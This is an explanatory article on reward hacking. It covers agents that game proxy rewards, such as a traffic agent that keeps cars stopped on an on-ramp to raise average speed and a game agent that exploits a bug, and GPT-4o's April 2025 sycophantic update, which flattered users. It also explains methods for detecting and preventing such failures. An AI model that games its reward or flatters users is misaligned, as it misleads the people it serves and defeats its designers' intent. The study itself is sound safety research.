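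| Traffic | Same | Penalty on lane changes too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Average speed replaces commute time | Indicator | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Low health, economic and political cost | Penalty on health cost too small | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Same | Political cost left out | Indicator | Yes | Yes |
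| Riverraid | Points with smooth movement | Weight on movement too small | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Same | Penalty for shooting added | Indicator | No | No |
| Insulin | Low expected cost of treatment | Health risk replaces cost | Indicator | Yes | No |

The true score fell for one of the four rewards with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong indicator, and the only one that covered too narrow an area. That last reward also uses speed in place of commute time, so the fall may not be due to the narrow area alone.

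Other ways of strengthening an agent had similar effects. When a traffic agent could control its acceleration more finely, its proxy score stayed about the same and its true score fell. More testing of the population gave the epidemic agent better information, but its true score dropped slightly.

### A car that stops so that others can go faster

In the clearest failure, the agent drives cars that have to merge onto a highway, and it is rewarded for high average speed instead of low average commute time. Small agents merge their cars, and the highway traffic slows down a little to let them in. Larger agents keep their cars stopped on the on-ramp. Highway traffic then doesn't have to slow down, and because the highway cars greatly outnumber those on the ramp, average speed rises. Average commute time also rises, because the people on the ramp never arrive.

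Average speed can rise even as the average commute gets longer. Suppose 20 cars each have one kilometre to travel. If the last car merges, all 20 drive at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds, and the average speed rises from 20 to 23.75 metres per second. But once the stopped car's journey has lasted 240 seconds, the average journey is back to 50 seconds, and it keeps growing for as long as the car waits. However long that is, the stopped car lowers the average speed by only a twentieth.

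Speed is a gamed indicator here, like the delay measure that excludes discarded packets. The speed readings are accurate but no longer reflect congestion, so changing the weight wouldn't fix the problem.

### Changes of behaviour at a threshold

Pan and colleagues call the switch from merging to stopping a phase transition. When agents exceed a certain size, their behavior changes qualitatively, with the proxy score jumping and the true score dropping. They found four such transitions, three in simulated traffic and one in the epidemic simulator.

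The epidemic agent's reward left out political cost. Larger agents learned to tighten restrictions earlier than smaller ones, before hospitals showed much sign of an outbreak. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which is good for health and the economy. But the true objective penalises early tightening because the public may resent new rules when there is no visible emergency.

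How much the missing term matters depends on its weight. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, print the formula. At each step, the true objective subtracts

10C + 10P + 0.1(s/4)^1.5 + 0.02d

Here C is the share of the population in critical condition, s is the restriction level from 0 to 4, and d is the size of any change in level. P, the political penalty, applies only when the agent raises restrictions by a level while fewer than 0.5% of people are infected, critically ill or dead. It grows from 0 at that threshold to 1 when nobody is in any of those groups.

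Raising restrictions by one level with no infections lowers the reward by 10 points, as much as spending 100 steps at the strictest level or having 1% of the population in critical condition for 100 steps. The wrong reward omits this penalty but keeps the other terms, so restoring the penalty would correct it.

Sudden changes make monitoring harder because the scores of smaller agents do little to predict them. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad agents from their behaviour. They measured how differently an unknown agent and a trusted agent of small or medium size would act in the same situations. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random bad agent as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 50%. Each of the three detectors they report scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks. The best scores were 71.4% on the stopped-car task and 88.1%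 on the epidemic task, where a detector that averaged the differences over time, instead of taking their range, scored only 45.2%.

### An insulin agent that is safer and more expensive

The insulin agent's training reward measured the risk of dangerous glucose levels. Larger agents reduced the patient's risk of hypoglycaemia (blood sugar that is too low) more than smaller ones, but they also used more insulin. The true objective was the expected cost of treatment, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. By this measure, the larger agents' treatment cost more overall. One visit costs as much as 4,219 units of insulin, so an extra unit a day pays for itself only if it prevents a visit every eleven or twelve years.

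Whether this counts as a failure depends on the patient. Pan and colleagues consider a patient who can't easily afford insulin and would choose the cheapest plan. A patient with good insurance might be happy with the larger agent. The health measure worked as intended, but the reward did not include cost, so the agent ignored it.

Later studies reverse the roles. *Correlated Proxies* trains the agent on the cost of treatment and treats health as the true objective. The cost formula that Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill print charges $0.32 per unit of insulin, about 13 cents for each reading below 70 milligrams per decilitre, and an enormous penalty for death. It charges nothing for high blood sugar, so an agent can save money by giving too little insulin. Training on either objective can therefore count as a failure, depending on which one the researchers treat as true.

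### Rewards that only look harmless

A "no" in the table means only that the true score did not fall as agents got larger. The reward may still be unsafe to optimise. In a separate experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the size of a Riverraid agent fixed and trained it for longer. The true objective rewarded staying alive and moving smoothly, but the proxy reward used in training gave smoothness too little weight. Both scores rose at first, but with more training the true score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

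If failures under longer training count as well as those under larger networks, wrong weights therefore failed in two of four cases rather than one. Training time may be a stronger test in this game, since a larger network doesn't always make a more capable agent. Wrong weights did harm here even though the reward contained both of the right goals. The same can happen in language models rewarded for correct and short answers.

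The other Riverraid reward also has a flaw. Agents earned it by surviving without shooting, while the true score was the ordinary game score. Better agents shot less but survived much longer and earned points for passing checkpoints, so the reward and the true score rose together. Some agents, however, found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock runs, and collected a high reward without flying.

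The traffic results raise a similar doubt. The detection tasks include one misweighted reward for each of the two road layouts. One of the researchers labelled 7 of 10 agents as problematic on the merging road and 9 of 12 on the narrowing one, yet the main table lists only one of these rewards as harmful. The labels compare agents with one another, so an agent could be labelled problematic even if size was not the cause.

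### Why a high correlation was not enough

Choosing a proxy that correlates strongly with the true objective may not prevent these problems. Pan and colleagues ran each agent 30 times at each of two points, when it had completed less than 1% of its training and when its proxy score peaked, and correlated its proxy and true scores across the runs. In most cases, the correlation was clearly positive even where hacking occurred. It was lower in the trained agents but still high. Only the speed reward on the merging road had a negative correlation.

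The correlation between proxy and true scores across one agent's runs describes how the scores vary together while the agent's policy stays the same. In the epidemic simulator, both scores could be higher in a mild outbreak than in a severe one. Training changes the policy, and the correlation doesn't show how that will affect the scores. Suppose a small agent's runs earn proxy and true scores of (1, 5), (2, 6) and (3, 7), and a large agent's runs earn (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 3). The correlation is perfect for each agent, but replacing the small agent with the large one raises the average proxy score by 3 and lowers the average true score by 4.

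Correlation still carried some information. The most strongly correlated pairs of rewards showed no hacking, and the negatively correlated pair showed the most.

### What nine cases say about frequency

The five failures in nine cases cannot be used to estimate how often wrong rewards fail in general, because Pan and colleagues built the cases by hand to cover a range of problems and chose how far each weight was from its correct value. Milder errors might have done no harm in some of the five cases, and more extreme ones might have caused failures in some of the other four.

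The difference in failures between the two kinds of error is also weak evidence. If the four failures had been spread at random across the eight rewards with wrong weights or indicators, the four with wrong weights would have had at most one failure 24% of the time. The difference also depends on how the errors are classified. Pan and colleagues count the missing political cost as a wrong indicator, but it could equally count as a weight of zero, which would give two failures in five for wrong weights and two in three for wrong indicators.

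The experiment shows that such failures can happen with standard algorithms in fairly detailed simulators, and that a more capable agent can do worse on the true objective than a less capable one. Later studies with the same simulators add little evidence about how often this happens, because they needed examples of hacking to work on. *Correlated Proxies* adjusted the training settings until agents reliably hacked the reward.

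### Keeping the agent close to a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under a reference policy, such as typical human driving. It also provides a way to train on such a proxy. Under typical human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation on the same road, but they measured it across whole runs of their own agents. The two findings are consistent because the correlation between two rewards depends on the policy.

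Human drivers almost never park on an on-ramp, so such behaviour barely affects the correlation under the reference policy. An agent trained on speed alone seeks it out. The remedy is to penalise the agent for drifting into situations that the reference policy rarely reaches. A theorem gives the size of the penalty:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − D√(1 − r²)) / r

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. The correlation is r, and D is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which compares how often the two policies reach each combination of situation and action. The divergence is the sum, over all combinations, of the new policy's squared share of time divided by the reference policy's share, with one subtracted from the total.

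Suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time stopped on the ramp. If the new policy spends 2% there and otherwise behaves in the same proportions, D is 0.1. If it spends half its time there, D is about 4.9. With a correlation of 0.8, the formula guarantees a true improvement once the proxy gain exceeds 0.06 standard deviations in the first case and about 3 in the second. There is no guarantee if the agent does something that the reference policy never does.

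Developers of language models already use this kind of penalty, but it usually compares the probabilities of actions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In the insulin simulator, small differences in action can add up. An agent that gives slightly less insulin every five minutes acts much like the reference policy at each step, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The table shows each method's median true score over five training runs. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

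| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on different actions (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Penalty on different situations and actions (chi-squared) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than the policy it started from. In traffic and insulin control, the chi-squared penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the epidemic, it closed only 11%, and the best variant, a KL penalty on situations alone, closed 21%. This is probably because the wrong reward in the epidemic leaves out political cost, so the agent can only pick it up indirectly from the governments' strategies that the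 reference policy imitates.

These results also depend on the penalty strength. The researchers tried several strengths and reported the one with the best true score, which an engineer couldn't do in practice. In traffic, a chi-squared penalty at a quarter of the best strength gave −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as no penalty. The theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation with a true reward that the engineer presumably can't measure.

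The same method helped a small language model, where a larger reward model stood in for the true objective. The language model's score fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty and rose to 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) continues this work in the traffic and epidemic simulators.

### Repairing a reward from comparisons

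Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct the wrong reward itself, whereas a penalty leaves it in place and limits how far the agent can pursue it. They train an agent on the proxy reward, pair its runs with runs of a reference policy, and ask which run in each pair is better. They then train a neural network on the answers to learn a correction, add the correction to the proxy, and repeat the process.

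More than one correction to the proxy reward can fit the judge's answers. If the proxy gives a higher reward to a run with a blocked ramp and the judge prefers one with normal driving, the method could lower the reward for blocking the ramp or raise the reward for normal driving. It tends to lower the first, because raising the reward for the preferred run can teach the agent to copy the reference policy and stop looking for anything better. Where the proxy already matches the judge's preference, the method is meant to leave the reward unchanged.

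Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared repairing the proxy reward with learning a reward from scratch, other ways of correcting the proxy, and penalties of the *Correlated Proxies* type. After two rounds, the repaired reward produced better agents than every alternative in the epidemic and insulin simulators, and it matched learning from scratch in traffic. The final agents outperformed the reference policy in all three simulators. The method worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy, whereas a penalty that keeps the agent near a poor policy would hold it back.

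Another test used an epidemic reward that cut the penalty for critical cases to a twentieth of its true weight. Under the true weights, having 1% of the population in critical condition carries the same penalty as the strictest restrictions. Under the wrong weights, the two penalties are equal only when 20% of the population is in critical condition. The method repaired this reward too, so it can correct wrong weights as well as missing terms and faulty indicators.

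The main weakness of the evidence is that no person judged any of the runs. A program chose between them according to the true reward, with some random error. Each round used 361 comparisons for traffic, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the epidemic, and a public-health expert would struggle to compare thousands of pairs of simulated epidemics. In a toy gardening task, doubling the judge's noise noticeably reduced performance. With the added noise, a choice the judge would have got right 90% of the time was right only 75% of the time.

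When the researchers trained new insulin agents on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair, the true score eventually fell. The comparisons had corrected the faults that earlier agents exposed, but longer training may have exposed others. The repaired traffic and epidemic rewards did not lead to this decline.

### Turning a description into weights

Repairing a reward requires training a new agent in every round, which is expensive and, for some real systems, unsafe. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) instead set the reward before any agent acts. One language model plays a stakeholder, such as a health official, and another plays a facilitator. They discuss the task, agree on a few measurable features, such as the share of people in critical condition or the severity of restrictions, and write each feature as a short program.

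The method then generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes and collects judgments of which is better. One pair might compare few critical cases under a long lockdown with more cases under looser rules. The outcomes in each pair differ in at most two features to keep the comparison simple. The method calculates a weight for each feature from these judgments, and the resulting reward function is an ordinary weighted sum.

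The researchers checked whether each reward ranked 500 simulated runs in the same order as the true one, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse. They did not train agents on these rewards. For the insulin objective that puts health first, they gave a language model a description like one a careful official might write. The reward that the model wrote directly from the description scored 0.27, while the weights derived from its answers to the comparison questions scored 0.85. The comparison method did worse than direct writing on a traffic objective that balances speed against safe distances.

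Political cost was again the difficult part of the epidemic objective. With 2,000 comparisons that followed the true reward, the method scored 0.94 when the objective excluded political cost and 0.73 when it included political cost. When a language model answered from a detailed written description, the scores were 0.71 without political cost and 0.32 with it, although the description stated how much political cost was worth in critical cases.

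A good ranking score is also weaker evidence than a trained agent would be, because the 500 runs came from agents training on the true reward and may include few of the odd behaviours that an agent would find by optimising a wrong one. The method can also only reproduce the objective that somebody describes. One of the study's two traffic objectives is the average speed of all vehicles. Given a detailed description, the method scored 0.97 on this objective. A language model that wrote the reward directly scored a perfect 1.00, which means it had recovered the same reward that led larger agents to block the on-ramp.

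## Why optimising a slightly wrong reward can lower the true return

Some of the wrong rewards in Pan and colleagues' simulators made larger agents do worse on the true objective, and others did not. Two mathematical studies help explain why. Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when two reward functions can rank two policies differently. Karwowski and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, follow an agent through training to find where the mismatch between rewards starts to lower the true return.

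### Hackable pairs

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite order:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is a policy's average return, so switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no two policies meet this condition, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any of three rooms. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 2, but the robot receives a reward of 1 for each room. The robot's weights are wrong, yet the two reward functions are unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more to the owner than any one. If a clean kitchen is worth 3 instead, they become hackable. The robot receives more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) than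 for cleaning only the kitchen (1), but the owner gets 2.5 instead of 3.

This robot has only eight policies. The main theorem covers larger sets, under these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions, and the agent can reach every state.
- The reward for a step depends only on that step and not on earlier history.
- The set of policies contains an "open" region, which means that around some policy in the set, every small adjustment of the action probabilities gives another policy in the set.

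Under these conditions, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The set of all stochastic policies meets the third condition, as does the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best return, so considering only good policies does not remove this restriction.

The proof describes each policy by its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is a linear function of these counts: the sum of each count multiplied by its reward. All the points with the same proxy return as a given policy lie on a flat surface, and all those with the same true return lie on another. If the two surfaces cross, there is a wedge between them where the proxy return is higher than the given policy's and the true return is lower. An open set of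 policies around the given one includes some in that wedge, however thin it is. The proxy and true rewards can therefore be unhackable only if the surfaces coincide, and because the returns are linear, surfaces that coincide at one policy coincide at every other.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same result with calculus. Unless the two returns rise fastest in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

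### Two weighted sums of the same indicators

Suppose an operator values speed and responsiveness equally, but the reward gives them weights of 4 and 1. A change that adds one unit of speed and removes two units of responsiveness raises the reward by 2 and lowers the true objective by 1. The same reversal occurs whenever gaining a unit of speed means losing between one and four units of responsiveness. With weights of 1.01 and 1, the loss would have to be between 1 and 1.01 units, but an agent that can adjust its behaviour finely enough still has policies that make such a trade.

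Two weighted sums of the same indicators are therefore hackable if their weights are in different proportions and the agent can vary the indicators independently. If speed and responsiveness always rose and fell together, every positive weighting would rank the policies the same way, so getting the proportions wrong would not matter.

A slightly wrong weight is less likely to reverse the order of two policies when the agent has only a few to choose from. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and responsiveness, and the true weights are 0.55 and 0.45. The speed-first policy is then worth 5.5, the response-first policy 4.5 and the compromise 4. A reward with weights of 0.58 and 0.42 ranks them in the same order, so the two rewards are unhackable on this set. But if the agent can also choose between policies at random, it could run speed-first a fifth of the time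 and the compromise the rest of the time. This mixture is worth 4.30 under the true weights, less than response-first. Under the wrong weights it scores 4.36 and response-first scores 4.20, so the order reverses.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that any finite set of policies allows some unhackable proxy that does not simply copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition they overlooked, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

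### A reversal that training may never find

The definition requires only that a reversal exists somewhere among the policies. It does not account for how an agent learns, which policies it is likely to try or how much true return it would lose. Nearly every imperfect reward is hackable in this sense, so the label cannot separate the rewards that harmed performance in Pan and colleagues' experiments from those that did not. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly argues that knowing a pair is hackable does not show whether the trained policy will do well.

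The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which an agent is unlikely to discover by maximising the proxy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which probably won't solve climate change along the way. They say their definition is arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

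Later definitions are narrower. The one in *Correlated Proxies* requires the optimised policy to do worse than a baseline, while the one in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) requires a reversal at the policy that maximises the proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which covers errors in an agent's model of its environment, excludes small reversals by counting one only if both differences in return exceed a chosen threshold.

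### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Karwowski and colleagues use the same visit counts to find out when further training starts to lower the true return. Each policy's counts define a point, and together the points form a convex shape with flat faces in many dimensions. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

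The angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree. Before measuring it, the researchers remove any part of a reward that is the same for every policy. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies identically. A step straight along the proxy direction also raises the true return as long as the angle is below 90 degrees.

An agent that starts inside the shape can take such steps until it meets a face. It then moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy return. The true return may keep rising or start to fall, depending on the face's tilt.

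In a two-dimensional example, the true reward points 30 degrees away from the proxy. The agent follows the proxy direction until it meets a wall. The line perpendicular to the wall lies between the two rewards, 10 degrees from the proxy. Before the wall, each unit of movement adds 1 to the proxy return and 0.87 to the true return. Along the wall, each unit adds only 0.17 to the proxy return and lowers the true return by 0.34. If the perpendicular were 40 degrees from the proxy, beyond the true reward, both returns would keep rising along the wall.

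The agent usually reaches several faces, and each one turns it further from the proxy direction, so the later parts of its path are the most likely to lower the true return. Those parts also add the least to the proxy return per unit of movement, as Karwowski and colleagues prove for the steepest path.

### A curved boundary and a straight one

The shape of the boundary also determines how much a given error in the weights lowers the true return. Suppose a network's achievable scores for speed and responsiveness fill a quarter circle with a radius of 1. With true weights of (1, 1), the best outcome is (0.71, 0.71), which has a true return of 1.41. With proxy weights of (4, 1), the agent ends at (0.97, 0.24), which has a true return of 1.21, about 86% of the best.

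On this boundary, a policy optimised for the wrong weights achieves a fraction of the best true return equal to the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, which is 31 degrees here. Small errors reduce the true return very little because the cosine hardly changes near zero degrees. For example, an error of 10 degrees reduces it by only 1.5%.

The agent's starting point determines whether the true return also falls during training. An agent that starts at (0, 0) and moves straight in the direction of the proxy weights reaches (0.97, 0.24) without a decline in true return. From (0.3, 0.6), the same direction takes it to the boundary at about (0.71, 0.70), which is very close to the best outcome. It then moves along the boundary to (0.97, 0.24). Its true return rises from 0.90 to 1.41 and then falls to 1.21, while its proxy return rises throughout.

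This run counts as hacking under the definition in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, because it involves a reversal at the proxy's best policy. It does not count under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* if the starting policy is the baseline, because the agent still ends with a higher true return than it started with.

Now suppose the boundary is a straight line from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0), so the network can have full responsiveness, half a unit of speed or any mixture of the two. Under the true weights, the responsive end is worth 1 and the fast end 0.5. The table shows the share of the best true return that remains after optimising with different proxy weights.

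| Proxy weights (speed, responsiveness) | Quarter circle | Straight edge |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| (1.5, 1) | 98% | 100% |
| (1.9, 1) | 96% | 100% |
| (2.1, 1) | 94% | 50% |
| (4, 1) | 86% | 50% |
| (10, 1) | 77% | 50% |

On the quarter circle, each increase in the speed weight moves the best policy a little further along the curve. On the straight edge, the best policy stays at one end until the weight passes 2, then jumps to the other end, which halves the true return. An engineer who tested weights of 1, 1.5 and 1.9 on the straight edge would get the same policy each time and have no warning of the drop.

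A jump in behaviour does not always mean a large loss. If the edge ran from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and the true weights were equal, the smallest change in the weights would send the agent to one end, but both ends would have the same true return.

In a finite decision problem, the boundary is made of flat pieces. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) uses this structure to trace the Pareto front from one deterministic policy to the next. A front with many short edges behaves much like the quarter circle, but one with a few long edges can produce sudden jumps.

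### How often the true return fell

Karwowski and colleagues looked for the rise and fall in small, randomly generated problems of four kinds:

- grids of up to 14 by 14 squares that the agent crosses
- grids with a cliff along one side, where the agent may slip
- networks of up to 512 states with random transitions
- branching trees up to nine levels deep

Each problem had two reward functions, drawn independently at random, one of which was treated as the true reward. The ten proxies for each problem were weighted sums of these two functions, each with different weights.

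The researchers calculated policies with value iteration, a standard method for small problems, rather than training neural networks. They varied the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly each policy was optimised for the proxy reward. At low pressure the policy was almost random, and at full pressure it maximised the proxy return. One way they set the pressure was to give the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, then shrink the bonus to increase the pressure.

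The drop is the peak true return minus the true return at full pressure, measured on a scale from 0 (the worst policy) to 1 (the best). If the true return peaked at 0.8 and ended at 0.6, the drop would be 0.2.

The true return dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, but most drops were small. This rate depends on how the researchers generated the problems and blended the rewards, so it is not an estimate of the risk for a mobile network or an advertising system.

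In further tests on random networks, proxies at a larger angle from the true reward tended to produce larger drops, and their true return usually peaked earlier. But the angle accounted for only 8% of the variation in the size of the drop. This is consistent with the geometry, since the same angle can be harmless or harmful depending on which faces the agent meets. Drops were slightly larger for agents that looked further ahead, and the number of states made no significant difference.

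### Stopping before the fall

If an engineer knows that the true reward lies within some angle θ of the proxy, the geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. After each update, the engineer divides the gain in proxy return by the distance that the policy has moved in visit counts. Training should stop before the first update for which

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × fastest possible rate of gain

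With θ at 30 degrees, the agent stops when its rate of gain falls below half the maximum. In the example with the wall, the rate falls to 0.17 of the maximum, so the agent stops at the wall. If the wall is tilted at 40 degrees, the rate is 0.64 of the maximum and the agent continues. Continuing is safe because every reward within 30 degrees of the proxy still rises along that wall.

The rule prevented a drop in every experiment. It also gave up a lot of true return, because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. The table shows the loss for the method that uses the unpredictability bonus.

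| Problem | Average loss of true return | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Grids, rewards drawn at random | 29% | 21% |
| Grids, with one penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

In some runs, stopping early gave the agent a higher true return than finishing training would have. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to the runs in which the true return would otherwise have dropped. On that line, the early-stopping rule does as well as full training when the drop it prevents is about a fifth of the full range of true return. Most drops were smaller and four cases in five had none, so the rule suits systems in which any decline would be unacceptable. An engineer who mainly wants a high average return would often do better to let training finish.

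The researchers suggest a less wasteful way to use the rule, in which the engineer responds to a stop signal by gathering more information about the true objective, correcting the proxy and resuming training. They prove that this procedure eventually reaches the best policy if the corrections keep shrinking the angle towards zero. Alternatively, the engineer can train for the worst case from the start by maximising the lowest return among all the rewards within the angle. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* applies a similar worst-case approach when the proxy's correlation is known instead of its angle.

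### Finite problems, unknown angles and changing indicators

Both studies assume finitely many states and actions, whereas speeds, delays and glucose levels vary continuously. Even in a finite problem, the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so calculating the exact shape soon becomes infeasible. An engineer can estimate visit counts from sample runs, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that this may take a lot of resources and give noisy results. The geometry also assumes that every policy is available, but a neural network can represent only some of them. A larger network may reach parts of the shape that a smaller one cannot, which could change where the true return starts to fall.

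The stopping rule needs a limit on the angle. In the experiments, the researchers could calculate the angle because they had created both rewards. If an engineer sets the limit too small, the true return may fall as far as it would without the rule. A limit that is too large is safe but wastes more of the possible gain.

The angle depends on how the indicators relate to each other as well as on their weights. Suppose two indicators have reward directions of equal length. If the directions are at right angles, weights of (4, 1) and (1, 1) are 31 degrees apart. If the directions are only 60 degrees apart, because similar behaviour serves both goals, the angle shrinks to 19 degrees. If they are 120 degrees apart, because the goals conflict, it grows to 46 degrees. The same mistake in the weights therefore causes a larger error in the reward direction when the goals conflict.

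For a proxy that a model learns from human comparisons, the amount of data can guide how far to optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K limits how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. The formula fitted their language-model experiments closely. It implies that K should grow only with the logarithm of M. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about a quarter. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about capability: an imperfect proxy can still improve on current performance if the agent's abilities are sufficiently limited.

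The examples with two sets of weights also assume that each indicator stays reliable as the agent improves. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation can make a measure unreliable. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, whether optimising a proxy does harm can depend on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the gap between the proxy and the goal.

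The delay indicator in the earlier example leaves out discarded packets. An engineer who is unsure only about the weights might calculate that the true objective lies within 31 degrees of the reward. But the true objective also penalises discarding packets, which no weighting of the existing indicators can do, so the real angle may be much larger. The stopping rule would then let training continue after call quality had begun to fall. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from direct, if expensive, evaluations of the true objective, such as expert judgement. For the network, people should rate calls from several policies, including some that discard many packets.

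## The ChatGPT update in which a new signal weakened the main one

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT, partly because users in a live test liked it. OpenAI had also just added user approval to the training reward. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the result as sycophancy, an excessive eagerness to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*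 (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly without retraining. On Monday 28 April the company began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that week. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its longer statement followed on 2 May.

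### How an added signal weakens the others

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI writes that "the set of reward signals, and their relative weighting, shapes the behavior" of the finished model.

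The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers these data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI does not say what the primary signal measures or whether its weight changed. The signal could have lost influence even if its weight stayed the same. For example, adding a second signal with half the weight of the first reduces the first signal's share of the total weight from 100% to about 67%.

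Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The main signal has weight 1 and approval has weight w. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its weights.

| Weight on approval (w) | Candid answer (0.8 + 0.4w) | Flattering answer (0.6 + 0.9w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
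| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.14 |

The candid answer scores higher when w is below 0.4. Above 0.4, the flattering answer's 0.5 lead on approval, multiplied by w, exceeds its 0.2 deficit on the main signal.

OpenAI also says that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. The same example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. With w at 0.3, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.92 to 0.87. Suppose another change makes flattering answers more polished, which raises their main score from 0.6 to 0.7. Without the approval signal, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.8 to 0.7. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.97 to 0.92.

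The weight on approval seems too large, since a smaller one would restore the candid answer. The indicator is flawed too, because a thumbs-up looks the same whether the answer helped the user or only pleased them. Reducing its weight also discards some of the useful information in the thumbs-down data.

### Tests that shared an indicator with the reward

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests and hands-on checks by experienced staff, then A/B tested the model with a small number of users. The automated evaluations generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it.

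The A/B test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The thumbs feedback was also part of the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on it. In the invented example, the flattering answer beats the other by 0.9 to 0.4 when the test measures only approval, however little approval counted in training. The other measures in the A/B test were not independent enough to help, because people who enjoy flattery may well prefer a flattering model and use it more often. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

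Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these subjective doubts justified holding back an update with good test results, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

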